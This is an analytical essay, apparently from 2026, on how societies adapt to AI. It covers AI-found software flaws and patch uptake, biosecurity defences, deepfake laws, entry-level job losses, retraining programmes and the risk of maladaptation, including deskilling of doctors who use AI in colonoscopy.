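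VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, counts only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls the result a staggering failure. The ledger shows 15 more fixes than in September, but Anthropic's summary count rose by 208 over the same period, from 421 to 629. VulnCheck itself has traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic, so the ledger looks incomplete and 629 is probably closer to the truth.

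VulnCheck makes a stronger point about the burden that AI-generated bug reports place on maintainers. The volunteers behind curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, published 34 reports they had received through a newer Anthropic service. They found that 19 were not security flaws, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and had yet to assess the other nine. A volunteer may need an afternoon to dismiss a false report that a model can easily generate, so careless bug-hunting on defenders' behalf can slow the defence down.

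### From a patch to a protected server

After developers release a patch, systems remain vulnerable until their operators install it. In October 2026 researchers using an OpenAI model reported two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind about 70 per cent of websites. Some government sites in Britain, Finland and Japan went offline as a precaution, according to The Korea Times' *What to know about the AI-detected security bug* (2026).

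PHP's maintainers had known of the problem since at least 2024 but could not settle on a fix. According to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026), the foundation behind the language has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors. The bottleneck was the same as in Project Glasswing, although people had found this flaw without AI, and AI made it urgent.

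OpenAI said that, as far as it knew, AI had found the flaws before attackers did, according to DT Next's *What Is PHP?*. But Amazon, which runs decoy servers to observe intruders, recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws four days before the patch came out. Someone may have leaked the details from the group preparing the fix. Defenders have trouble keeping a head start when dozens of organisations have to share the secret.

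Nearly a week after the patch, 32.5 million PHP services still ran a vulnerable version and 11.2 million ran a repaired one, according to scans by the company Censys reported in Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026). Updates had surged for two days and then dropped sharply. By then the US cybersecurity agency had confirmed that attackers were using the flaws. The scans overstate the exposure somewhat, because some suppliers repair old versions without changing the version number. However, another 60 million services did not reveal their version.

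### Have successful attacks increased?

So far, the number of flaws known to be exploited has grown more slowly than the number discovered. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) counted 495 flaws that attackers were newly known to be exploiting in the first half of 2026, 10 per cent more than in the previous six months. The number of published flaws grew by 45 per cent. About 200 flaws were attacked within a month of publication, much as in 2024 and 2025. Attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI, close to the rate for flaws in general.

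Attackers did get faster by one measure, as the median time from a flaw's publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80. Rapid7 (2026) also found signs of worsening in an earlier comparison, with the number of newly disclosed serious flaws under attack rising from 71 to 146 in 2025. Both companies sell security products, and they count different things. Garrity's figures stop in June, when Mythos-class models were still mostly in defenders' hands, so they cannot show what happens after such models spread.

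Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) received 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to August 2026, of which 80 were nationally significant, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*. It received 1,727 reports in the previous year but classed 204 incidents as nationally significant, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK* (2025). The fall of more than half in nationally significant incidents is welcome, but it could reflect luck, fewer campaigns by a few criminal groups, or a change in what organisations report, so it is poor evidence that AI has strengthened Britain's defences.

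According to techUK's *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them* (2026), none of the AI use the NCSC observed in real incidents enabled a new class of attack. Most successful intruders still exploited familiar weaknesses, including flaws that victims had not patched in time. Ordinary precautions therefore still work against much of what attackers do with AI. But the NCSC expects AI-powered malware to be used in a ransomware attack on critical British infrastructure by 2028.

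### Why biology is the harder test

A vaccine needs factories, trials, cold storage and someone to give each injection, whereas a software patch can be copied for almost nothing and installed automatically overnight. Leicht and Phillips-Robins call perfect resilience to pathogens costly, slow and nearly impossible. A pathogen can also spread by itself, so one successful release may be all an attacker needs. But biological defenders have an advantage that cybersecurity lacks, because some of their defences work against almost any airborne disease, including one nobody has seen before.

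DNA synthesis screening acts earliest, before an attacker has the material. Many large suppliers screen orders voluntarily through an industry consortium founded in 2009, but a customer can still go to a supplier outside it. In a test the FBI knew about, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them.

The law does little to close this gap. In 2024 the White House told researchers with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace that policy within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a new version. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill in 2026 that would require suppliers to screen. Britain's 2024 guidance is voluntary. The European Commission proposed mandatory screening in its Biotech Act in December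 2025, but the proposal is not binding until the European Parliament and the member states adopt it.

AI makes screening harder and can also improve it. Bruce Wittmann and colleagues at Microsoft reported in *Science* in 2025 that AI design tools could rework harmful proteins so that suppliers' software missed many of them. They warned suppliers privately before publishing, and an update raised detection of the most worrying designs to about 97 per cent. The episode resembles a small Project Glasswing, except that a few software makers could fix the problem for all their users, though this did not help suppliers that don't screen.

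If a pathogen does get out, earlier detection gives people more time to respond. PCR, the standard laboratory test, looks for genetic sequences specified in advance, so it would miss an unknown virus. Untargeted sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, such as sewage or aircraft wastewater, and can reveal a new virus that is spreading. If infections double every three days, detecting an outbreak when one person in 1,000 has been infected, rather than one in 100, gains about ten days. That would be too little time to make a vaccine but could be enough to hand out masks from a stockpile.

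The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, wants to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. Britain's first Covid-19 vaccine took about three times as long. US policy has moved away from that goal. In August 2025, the health department cancelled 22 projects worth nearly $500 million on mRNA vaccines, the fastest type to redesign.

### The 18-fold estimate

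Air cleaning, quick isolation and stronger immunity could reduce spread in the meantime. Buterin estimates that better air could cut the transmission of airborne diseases 4-fold, that telling infected people at once to quarantine could cut it 3-fold, and that a general boost to immune defences in the airways could cut it 1.5-fold. He offers the figures as part of an argument about whether humanity could survive an AI takeover, but they matter just as much for an attack by people. Multiplied together they give

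4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

He concludes that no existing airborne disease, even measles, could then spread. The usual check is the basic reproduction number, R₀, which is the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune. An outbreak grows if each case infects more than one person on average and shrinks if it infects fewer. Textbooks usually put R₀ for measles between 12 and 18. An 18-fold cut would leave 0.67 infections per case if R₀ is 12, so the outbreak would fade, but exactly one if R₀ is 18, so it would neither grow nor reliably shrink. In 2017 Fiona Guerra and colleagues reviewed published estimates for measles and found some well above 18.

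The calculation also assumes that everyone adopts all three measures. If a measure that cuts transmission f-fold covers a share c of contacts between people, it multiplies average transmission by 1 − c(1 − 1/f). The next table applies this formula to all three measures, assuming that their coverage is independent.

| Coverage of each measure | Overall reduction | Infections per case, R₀ = 3 | R₀ = 12 | R₀ = 18 |
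|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.9-fold | 1.0 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| 80% | 7.3-fold | 0.4 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| 100% | 18-fold | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

The first strain of Covid-19 had an R₀ of about 3. Covering half of all contacts would nearly stop such a virus, but covering 80 per cent would not stop measles in a population without immunity. Real coverage is also likely to cluster, because places that can afford clean air can usually afford rapid tests. If the same 80 per cent of contacts had all three protections and the rest had none, the reduction would be only about 4-fold.

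The effects may not be independent either. Suppose a measles case would infect 18 people, two of them at home, where neither clean air in public buildings nor quarantine helps. The two measures reduce the other 16 infections 12-fold, to 1.3. Adding the two at home gives 3.3, which the 1.5-fold immune effect reduces to 2.2, so the outbreak still grows. Something like this happened in the 1940s. Ultraviolet lamps in some Philadelphia classrooms appeared to reduce measles greatly, but a later trial in rural New York found much less benefit, probably because the children also shared school buses.

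Reasonable evidence supports the 4-fold figure within a single room. Giorgio Buonanno and colleagues (2022) compared more than 10,000 classrooms in Italy's Marche region and found at least 74 per cent fewer Covid-19 infections among pupils in classrooms with mechanical ventilation, which is close to a 4-fold cut. But the study was not a randomised trial, and it covered only infections linked to the classroom.

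The other two figures are less certain. Isolation depends on people staying at home and on tests that detect infection within hours, which few people have. In British surveys from the first year of Covid-19, only about 43 per cent of people with symptoms said they had fully isolated. A large trial tested general immune boosting by giving health workers the BCG tuberculosis vaccine, and found no reduction in Covid-19. Buterin thinks all three figures could go much higher with better technology, though he calls his arguments speculative.

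### What is possible and what people have installed

In cybersecurity, a well-staffed company that controls its own code can now find and fix flaws faster than was possible a year earlier. The 2026 evidence suggests that such companies can keep up with attackers, at least while defenders' best tools are better than attackers' tools. This evidence does not cover organisations that run other people's software. The NCSC expects well-resourced organisations to gain most from using AI in defence, while those with old technology and little money fall behind and become more attractive targets.

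Hospitals and utilities often belong to the second group. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* (2026), citing the NCSC's review, reports that energy companies still have systems that nobody meant to connect to the internet. Disconnecting old machines from the network and keeping working backups may help such organizations more than another bug-finding model. Poorer countries get open-source patches free, but they still need staff to install them and to rebuild systems after an attack. Even Costa Rica, which is richer than most developing countries, declared a national emergency in 2022 after criminals disabled systems at its finance ministry and other agencies.

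In biology, the gap between what defenders could do and what they have put in place is wider. Engineers know how to clean indoor air, but only about 3 per cent of the classrooms in the Marche study had mechanical ventilation. Suppliers know how to screen DNA orders, but most governments do not require them to. Scientists can design a vaccine within days of seeing a virus's genome, yet at the end of 2021, a year after the first Covid-19 vaccinations, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. A fast-spreading engineered virus would probably reach most of those countries before any vaccine did, and for some time their main defences would be masks and keeping people apart.

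## Can laws, labour markets and public institutions adjust to AI?

Adjusting to AI also means changing laws, jobs and the routines of government, which companies cannot do by updating their software. How well a society manages these changes depends partly on how quickly AI comes into everyday use.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly. *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, distinguishes between AI methods, the products companies build with them, and people's adoption of those products. Methods can improve suddenly, but products take longer, and adoption takes longer still because organisations have to change how they work. Their main precedent is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors barely raised measured productivity. Factories made large gains only after their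 owners redesigned them around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

Narayanan and Kapoor see a similar pattern in generative AI. In August 2024 about 40 per cent of US adults used it, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours. Adoption is slower where mistakes are dangerous. A sepsis prediction tool from the health software company Epic did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI's economic effects to take decades, which would give institutions time to adjust.

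Their reasoning is about organisations, but much misuse of AI doesn't require an organisation. In their later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they acknowledge that an attacker can do harm without going through the slow process by which organisations adopt AI.

### Fake intimate images

A teenager can make a fake nude picture of a classmate with only a photograph and a "nudify" app. Such tools began to spread in 2017, according to Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). The Legal 500's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026), an article by a law firm that represents victims, reports that people had downloaded them 483 million times from app stores by April 2026. It also cites a UNICEF figure of 1.2 million children whose images were turned into sexual deepfakes in 2025.

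The US Congress took about eight years to respond to deepfakes. By then almost every state had some criminal rule on them, according to the privacy association IAPP. The federal Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, immediately made it a crime to knowingly publish a real or synthetic intimate image of someone without their consent. Platforms had a year to prepare. Since 19 May 2026 they have had to remove a reported image, and any identical copies they know of, within 48 hours of a valid request, according to the FTC (2026), the US consumer protection agency that enforces this duty.

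Both parts of the act are adaptation, because they can reduce harm even if the apps stay as they are. In Bernardi and colleagues' scheme, the criminal penalty is avoidance and the removal duty is a remedy. But victims can't request removal until they find out that an image exists, which the Legal 500 article says is difficult without uploading their picture to a search tool. Someone with the app can then make a different image in seconds, and the victim has to send a new request.

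Most of the early evidence is about enforcement and does not show whether fewer images are circulating. The FTC has opened a complaints website, and its *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explains how to use it when a platform misses the removal deadline. It has also sent warning letters to 12 nudify companies that appeared to offer victims no way to request removal. Each violation can cost a company up to $53,088.

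The European Union has acted closer to the source of the harm. Since 2 December 2026, its AI Act has banned the sale and use of AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, reports that providers must build in adequate safeguards before they put a system on the EU market.

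Most of this is mitigation, because it changes the systems or who can get them. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament and one of the ban's architects, told Entrevue that he wanted to ban the technology instead of reprimanding platforms, and that the European Commission had not done enough about the problem. Commission executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen defended the ban on similar grounds when it took effect. According to the Romanian report *Regulamentul UE privind inteligența artificială interzice aplicațiile de „nudificare” neconsensuală*, she said that removing content after the harm is done, or disclosing its origin, is nowhere near enough. In the terms used for climate change, she was saying that the residual damage was too high.

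It is too early to measure what the ban has achieved. Philipp Hacker, a law professor quoted by Entrevue, expects it to make such images harder to produce, but authorities will struggle to reach platforms hosted outside the EU. They also cannot recall software that people have already downloaded. They may be most effective if they focus on the few companies through which most users find the apps. On the first day of the ban, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep nudify apps from spreading through their services.

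American states may find it harder to ban nudify tools. Minnesota passed such a law, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in July 2026 to block it. Masnick (2026), a technology writer, thinks people should shun nudify apps but considers the law far too broad and clearly unconstitutional. If courts agree, Americans will depend more on having images removed after the harm is done.

### Labels and election rules

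A provenance label is a record attached to a file, or a pattern hidden in it, that shows whether AI made the file. The AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable form. For systems on the market before 2 August 2026, this duty began on 2 December, according to *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (Faisal, 2026).

Labels help viewers only if platforms display them. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded a labelled AI video to eight social media platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and it put the notice in a description they had to open. A label also does little for the victim of a fake nude, who can be humiliated even when everyone knows the picture is fake.

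Regulators have sometimes acted much faster on election deepfakes than Congress did on intimate images. In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote. Within three weeks the US communications regulator ruled that a 1991 law on robocalls already covered AI voices, so it did not have to wait for a new one. It later fined the consultant behind the calls $6 million, although a jury acquitted him of criminal charges in 2025. New laws have fared worse. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two California laws against deceptive election deepfakes.

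It is difficult to credit any of these rules with protecting an election, because the harm was smaller than many people had feared. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 political deepfakes from elections in 2024 and found no intent to deceive in half of them. They also argued that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. But video generators have improved greatly since then, so these findings are only weak reassurance about later elections.

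### Fewer first jobs

In the labour market, the clearest warning concerns people at the start of their careers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, analysed records from ADP, the largest US payroll company. They followed a fixed set of firms with 3.5 to 5 million employees and ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or take over. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations. It grew by about 10 per cent in the others. The ratio between the two is

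0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81

Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19 per cent below where it would have been if it had kept pace, compared with 15 per cent in July 2025. The shortfall came mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, and it was concentrated in jobs where people use AI mostly to replace human tasks. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6 per cent.

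Economists disagree about the cause. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates, which rose sharply in 2022 and made firms cautious about hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked, and that it persists when they control for each occupation's sensitivity to rates or leave out technology firms.

Other objections are harder to dismiss, and the economists raise several themselves. The gap shrinks when they control for education, so part of it may reflect a weak market for graduates in general. Some of the divergence began before generative AI. The gap is also larger in the ADP data, which overrepresent big firms, than in national surveys. The economists call their findings descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap.

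Studies using other data have found mixed results. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked Danish workers' use of chatbots to their pay records and ruled out average effects on earnings or hours of more than about 2 per cent, but their data end in 2024, and the American gap has grown since. According to a policy brief from Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR, other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain. A real change in entry-level hiring seems likely, but how much of it is due to AI remains uncertain.

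This evidence partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, who did not expect sudden mass unemployment. But if AI caused even half of a 19 per cent gap that opened in under four years, the evidence fits less well with a transition that takes decades. A firm can stop hiring trainees long before it reorganises the rest of its work.

Some young people may have adjusted by taking jobs less exposed to AI, where employment in their age group grew. This growth did not make up for the losses in more exposed jobs. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample was about 2 per cent lower than in November 2022, while it had grown in every older group. Nor did pay fall in a way that might have encouraged firms to keep hiring beginners. Firms acted before public institutions noticed the gap, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues first documented in August 2025, nearly three years after ChatGPT appeared.

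### What retraining and income support have achieved

Governments have tried for decades to help people who lose work to trade or technology, with modest results. In 2018 David Card, Jochen Kluve and Andrea Weber combined more than 200 studies of programmes for jobseekers. The average effect on employment was close to zero in the first year and became more positive after two or three years, especially for training. In a large American trial published in the 2010s, researchers randomly offered some jobseekers money for training and others only help from an adviser. After about two and a half years, those offered money for training earned no more than the others.

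The closest American precedent is Trade Adjustment Assistance, which paid for retraining and extended benefits for workers who lost their jobs to imports. Benjamin Hyman compared workers whose applications happened to go to lenient officials with those whose applications went to stricter ones. Workers who got help earned about $50,000 more over the next ten years, but by the end of that period they no longer earned more each year. The programme also reached few of the people who needed it. When Chinese imports surged in the 2000s, disability and retirement payments in the affected areas rose by far more than trade assistance did. The programme stopped taking new groups of workers in 2022, when Congress let it lapse.

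Some designs have worked better. In trials that Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed in 2022, programmes that trained people for particular industries, screened applicants and worked closely with employers raised earnings by 14 to 39 per cent in the year after training. These programmes were small, selected motivated people and prepared them for jobs that employers wanted to fill. Some trained people for entry-level IT jobs, for which demand may now be weaker. Wage insurance, which temporarily replaces part of the lost pay when someone takes a lower-paid job, helped older workers return to work sooner.

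People also differ in how well they can cope without help. A Brookings review describes work by Sam Manning and Tomás Aguirre on which workers are most likely to adapt if AI takes their jobs, based on their savings, age, transferable skills and local job market. Most of the workers highly exposed to AI were fairly well placed to adapt, but about 6 million were not, and most of those were women in clerical jobs.

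Most of these schemes are poorly suited to young people who have never been hired. They have no layoff to trigger help, and American unemployment insurance generally requires recent work. Wage insurance depends on a previous wage, which they don't have. Subsidies for hiring trainees might suit them better, though some of the money would go to firms that would have hired trainees anyway.

### Rehearsing an emergency

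A government can also adjust by practising for a crisis. Between June 2025 and April 2026, RAND ran seven two-hour games in which players acted as the US president's most senior national security advisers. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes a scenario in which China runs a covert influence campaign that exploits Americans' anger about AI safety and jobs lost to AI, then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. The players included former federal officials, academics, law students and RAND researchers. Notetakers recorded each discussion on a standard form, and the researchers looked for themes that recurred across the games.

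Players found it hard to tell protest, foreign influence, cyber intrusion and sabotage apart, so they struggled to identify who was responsible in time to respond usefully. They doubted that the usual diplomatic, economic and cyber responses would be enough. State and local officials might face such a campaign first, without clear communication with federal agencies. The United States and its allies also lacked good ways to attribute an attack jointly. The researchers' recommendations include written plans for such incidents, agreed lines of authority and better information-sharing.

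Games like these are good at revealing when nobody knows whom to contact, but they are much weaker evidence of how a real campaign would unfold. All seven used the same basic scenario, and players had two hours to work through it. The players concluded that hostile messages succeed mainly because the people they target already distrust the government and AI companies. That is plausible, but it is what the players believed, and the games did not test it on the public. The games also did not measure whether the recommended changes would speed up a response.

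Drawing on the games, RAND recommends that the government treat public trust as a national security priority, partly by supporting retraining. If past programmes are a guide, retraining may do little to win back trust unless it leads to jobs.

### Who is preparing, and who pays

Bengio and colleagues judge efforts to build resilience to AI "uneven and largely untested". This is compatible with the case for slow adoption, because governments may not use the time they have to adjust. Kapoor and Narayanan trace the US government's neglect of resilience to veto points and procedures that have accumulated over decades. As an example of the federal response, they cite a letter in which members of Congress recommended better coordination on cyber risks.

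The Take It Down Act passed with strong support from both parties, but most of its cost falls on platforms. It did not require Congress to pay for thousands of local projects, as retraining or better hospital security would.

The largest sum announced by a private donor comes from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. It describes an initial commitment of $25 billion across two programmes, one on life sciences and curing diseases and the other on AI resilience. The foundation has not said in its main statements how it will divide the money between them. Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*, says only that it will invest the sum "in the years ahead". Taylor, in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, expected it to spend at least $1 billion over the first year on these programmes, jobs and community projects.

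Zaremba, who leads the resilience programme, reports that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants, about 0.5 per cent of the $25 billion. The programme covers biological defence, cybersecurity, the effects of AI on young people and the safety of AI models. Work on model safety changes the systems themselves, so that part of the money would pay for mitigation. Siddarth and Zaremba explain in *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* that economic adjustment has a separate budget of $250 million. They acknowledge the "mixed evidence" on retraining and want to test other kinds of support, including wage insurance.

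OpenAI also gives support directly. Its largest offer, worth $1 billion, is subsidised access to its own cybersecurity tools, with training and technical help, for organisations such as water utilities and community banks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny*. By comparison, it gave 14 independent research and pilot projects a combined $1 million and up to $1 million in product credits, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI partners with Yonsei University for advanced AI research* (2026). Public grants for this kind of research have been small too. In 2024 the British government announced £8.5 million for work on protecting society from AI risks.

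A developer has its own reasons to fund adaptation. Better-prepared hospitals and banks make each new model less dangerous, which weakens the case for restricting it. The foundation also owns a large share of OpenAI, and OpenAI points out that this stake will gain value as the company succeeds. One advantage is that money for resilience can grow as AI spreads, a little like revenue from a pollution tax. But the foundation would lose money if research it funded led to rules that cut OpenAI's sales.

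Donors less close to OpenAI can have a similar problem. Stan (2026) writes in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Coefficient Giving, a major funder of AI safety research, is waiting for AI companies to list on the stock market before its next large wave of money arrives.

The conflict of interest matters little for an air filter, which cleans the air whoever bought it, but it matters more for studies of whether AI is taking jobs from young people or harming children, because a funder can influence which questions researchers ask. Siddarth and Zaremba promise to support independent measurement of AI's economic effects. Researchers could make that independence more credible by securing the right to publish whatever they find and getting some of their money from governments or from donors with no stake in AI companies.

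## When does adapting make a society more vulnerable or more dependent?

Some adaptation does harm. The IPCC's *Introduction to WGII AR6 Fact Sheets* defines maladaptation as "actions that may lead to increased risk of adverse climate-related outcomes". Such actions may, now or later, add to emissions, lower people's welfare or shift vulnerability onto someone else. A flood wall does the last of these if it sends the water into the next village. The harm is usually unintended. *Navigating the continuum between adaptation and maladaptation* (Reckien, Magnan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes maladaptation from failure. A flood siren that nobody hears is an example of failure.

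### Five signs and Melbourne's water supply

In *Maladaptation*, Barnett and O'Neill (2010) list five ways an adaptation can do harm. Compared with the alternatives, it can raise greenhouse gas emissions, disproportionately burden the most vulnerable people, have high opportunity costs, weaken the incentive to adapt, or set a path that limits later choices.

Their example is Melbourne, where rainfall had been below average every year since 1996. In 2007 the state government announced a desalination plant at Wonthaggi and a pipeline to bring water from northern Victoria, at a combined cost of at least A$4.25 billion. Barnett and O'Neill found all five signs:

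- **Emissions:** Running the plant would produce more than 900,000 tonnes of greenhouse gases a year. The government promised to offset this with new renewable power, but that power could otherwise have replaced coal.
- **Burdens:** Water charges would rise by about 11 per cent a year until 2013, which would hurt poor households most. The plant would also stand on sites significant to the Bunurong Aboriginal community, who opposed it.
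- **Opportunity cost:** By an official estimate, highly treated wastewater could supply 42 per cent more water than both projects at 60 per cent of the cost.
- **Incentives:** Households had cut their water use and installed rainwater tanks. A large government supply would tell them that they no longer needed to.
- **Locked-in paths:** The projects would commit money and institutions for decades. Santa Barbara in California had built a desalination plant in 1990 and, after the rains returned, was still paying to maintain it unused.

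Later events make the verdict less clear. Melbourne's drought ended in 2010, the plant was ready in 2012, and the city took no water from it until 2017. The plant has supplied water in several years since then. Santa Barbara restarted its own plant in 2017, during another drought. An idle plant can be reasonable insurance, so the comparison with recycled wastewater is a stronger objection than the idleness. Reckien and colleagues treat adaptation and maladaptation as two ends of a continuum because a measure can move along it as conditions change, and people may place the same measure at different points depending on how it affects them.

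### The levee effect

Protection can also increase the damage it was meant to prevent. In the 1940s, the geographer Gilbert White described how this happens on American flood plains. Researchers now call it the levee effect, after the banks that hold back rivers.

Suppose a river floods 100 houses once every ten years on average, causing $100,000 of damage to each. The town builds a levee that stops all but the once-a-century flood. The floodplain now looks safe, so banks lend, families build, and after some decades it has 1,500 houses. Most of the newcomers have never seen the river flood.

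| | Houses | Yearly chance of a flood | Damage per flood | Average damage per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No levee | 100 | 10% | $10 million | $1 million |
| Levee, same houses | 100 | 1% | $10 million | $0.1 million |
| Levee, more houses | 1,500 | 1% | $150 million | $1.5 million |

Average damage ends up higher than before, even though the levee works as designed. Damage reaches its earlier average at 1,000 houses, or at 500 if newcomers take so few precautions that each house suffers twice the damage. The levee may still have been worthwhile, because 1,400 more households have somewhere to live. It was not worthwhile if those households misjudged the risk, or if they built there because someone else would pay for the damage.

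After Hurricane Betsy flooded New Orleans in 1965, Congress authorised new defences. The planning scholar Raymond Burby later found that 79 per cent of the project's officially estimated benefits were to come from new development that the defences would make possible. Hurricane Katrina flooded much of that development in 2005.

### How common is maladaptation?

Nobody has a reliable estimate of how often adaptation projects cause harm. A study of more than 300 climate initiatives, which the IPCC cited in 2022, found that a third might have unintended harmful effects.

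Another review gathered 363 findings on adaptation in farming and on coasts in low- and middle-income countries. In farming, about 69 per cent of the findings were positive, 19 per cent neutral and 12 per cent negative. On coasts, most of the harm to livelihoods appeared in a single survey of 130 households in Bangladesh that had moved away from flood-prone land. Their living conditions, food supply and access to drinking water had worsened. Since one study could contribute many findings, the percentages do not measure the share of projects that did harm.

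Studies of individual projects better explain why adaptation goes wrong. *Adaptation Interventions and their Effect on Vulnerability in Developing Countries*, a critical review of internationally funded projects, found that some reinforced vulnerability, moved it elsewhere or created new kinds. It attributes these failures to planners who understood too little about why people were vulnerable, gave those people an unequal say in the projects, relabelled existing development work as adaptation, or did not question how success was defined.

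The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* reports more evidence of maladaptation than in its previous assessment, though this may be partly because more people are looking for it. Maladaptation could also increase as the hazard grows. *Effectiveness of water-related adaptation decreases with increasing warming* pooled model projections for warming of 1.5°C to 4°C and found that as the temperature rose, water measures worked less well and harmful outcomes increased.

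### The five signs as questions about AI

Each sign has a rough counterpart for a society adjusting to AI.

| Sign of maladaptation | Question about an adjustment to AI |
|---|---|
| Higher emissions | Does it make dangerous AI capabilities stronger or more widespread? |
| Burdens on the most vulnerable | Do its mistakes fall on people who can least afford or contest them? |
| High opportunity cost | Would something simpler protect people as well for less? |
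| Weaker incentives to adapt | Do people stop practising, checking or repairing because of it? |
| Locked-in paths | Who could still do the work without it, and how soon? |

The last two matter most for adjustments that rely on AI, because they concern what people can still do if the AI fails. Examples are AI in medical diagnosis, AI-run cyber defence, AI systems that check other AI systems, and automated public administration.

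### What happened to doctors who used AI

Medical diagnosis has the most direct measurements of lost skill, but even there the evidence is limited. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study.

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI system can mark suspicious spots on the doctor's screen. Four Polish clinics installed one in late 2021 and then switched it on or off according to the date. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before the installation with those done without AI in the three months after it. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

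The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of examinations (226 of 795) before the clinics had AI, and in 22.4 per cent (145 of 648) afterwards. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the fall remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

Other changes could explain some of the fall. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists and total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have been more rushed, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Rates also fell furthest at the two clinics where they were initially highest, as one would expect if those initial rates were partly luck. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination barely changed.

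The result for examinations with AI is also odd, because doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of them, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided before AI was introduced, although the difference was not statistically significant. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided work had already worsened. But a change in the patients could also have lowered the rates both with and without AI, and then some of the apparent deskilling would not be real.

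If the effect is real, doctors may be losing attention more than skill. Three months is a short time for doctors with an average of nearly 28 years' experience to forget how to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors become less motivated and focused without AI, and cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less when AI was helping them.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. The trial measured the share of examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

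| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before. The two studies are compatible, because the Polish doctors still had AI on other days during the period when their unaided work was measured. Pedersen and colleagues infer that any deskilling may fade once the AI is gone.

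That is encouraging but far from settled. The experienced group's result is uncertain enough to be consistent with a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the Polish one. The AI had also not improved those doctors' results, so they may never have relied on it. The less experienced doctors had about a year and a half more practice by the last phase, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in that phase.

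Other studies also provide evidence against deskilling. A three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues found no decline in doctors' performance in examinations without AI, and an accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues caution that over three years doctors may improve for other reasons. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reported that doctors who had trained with AI did better work later, but the study included only six doctors.

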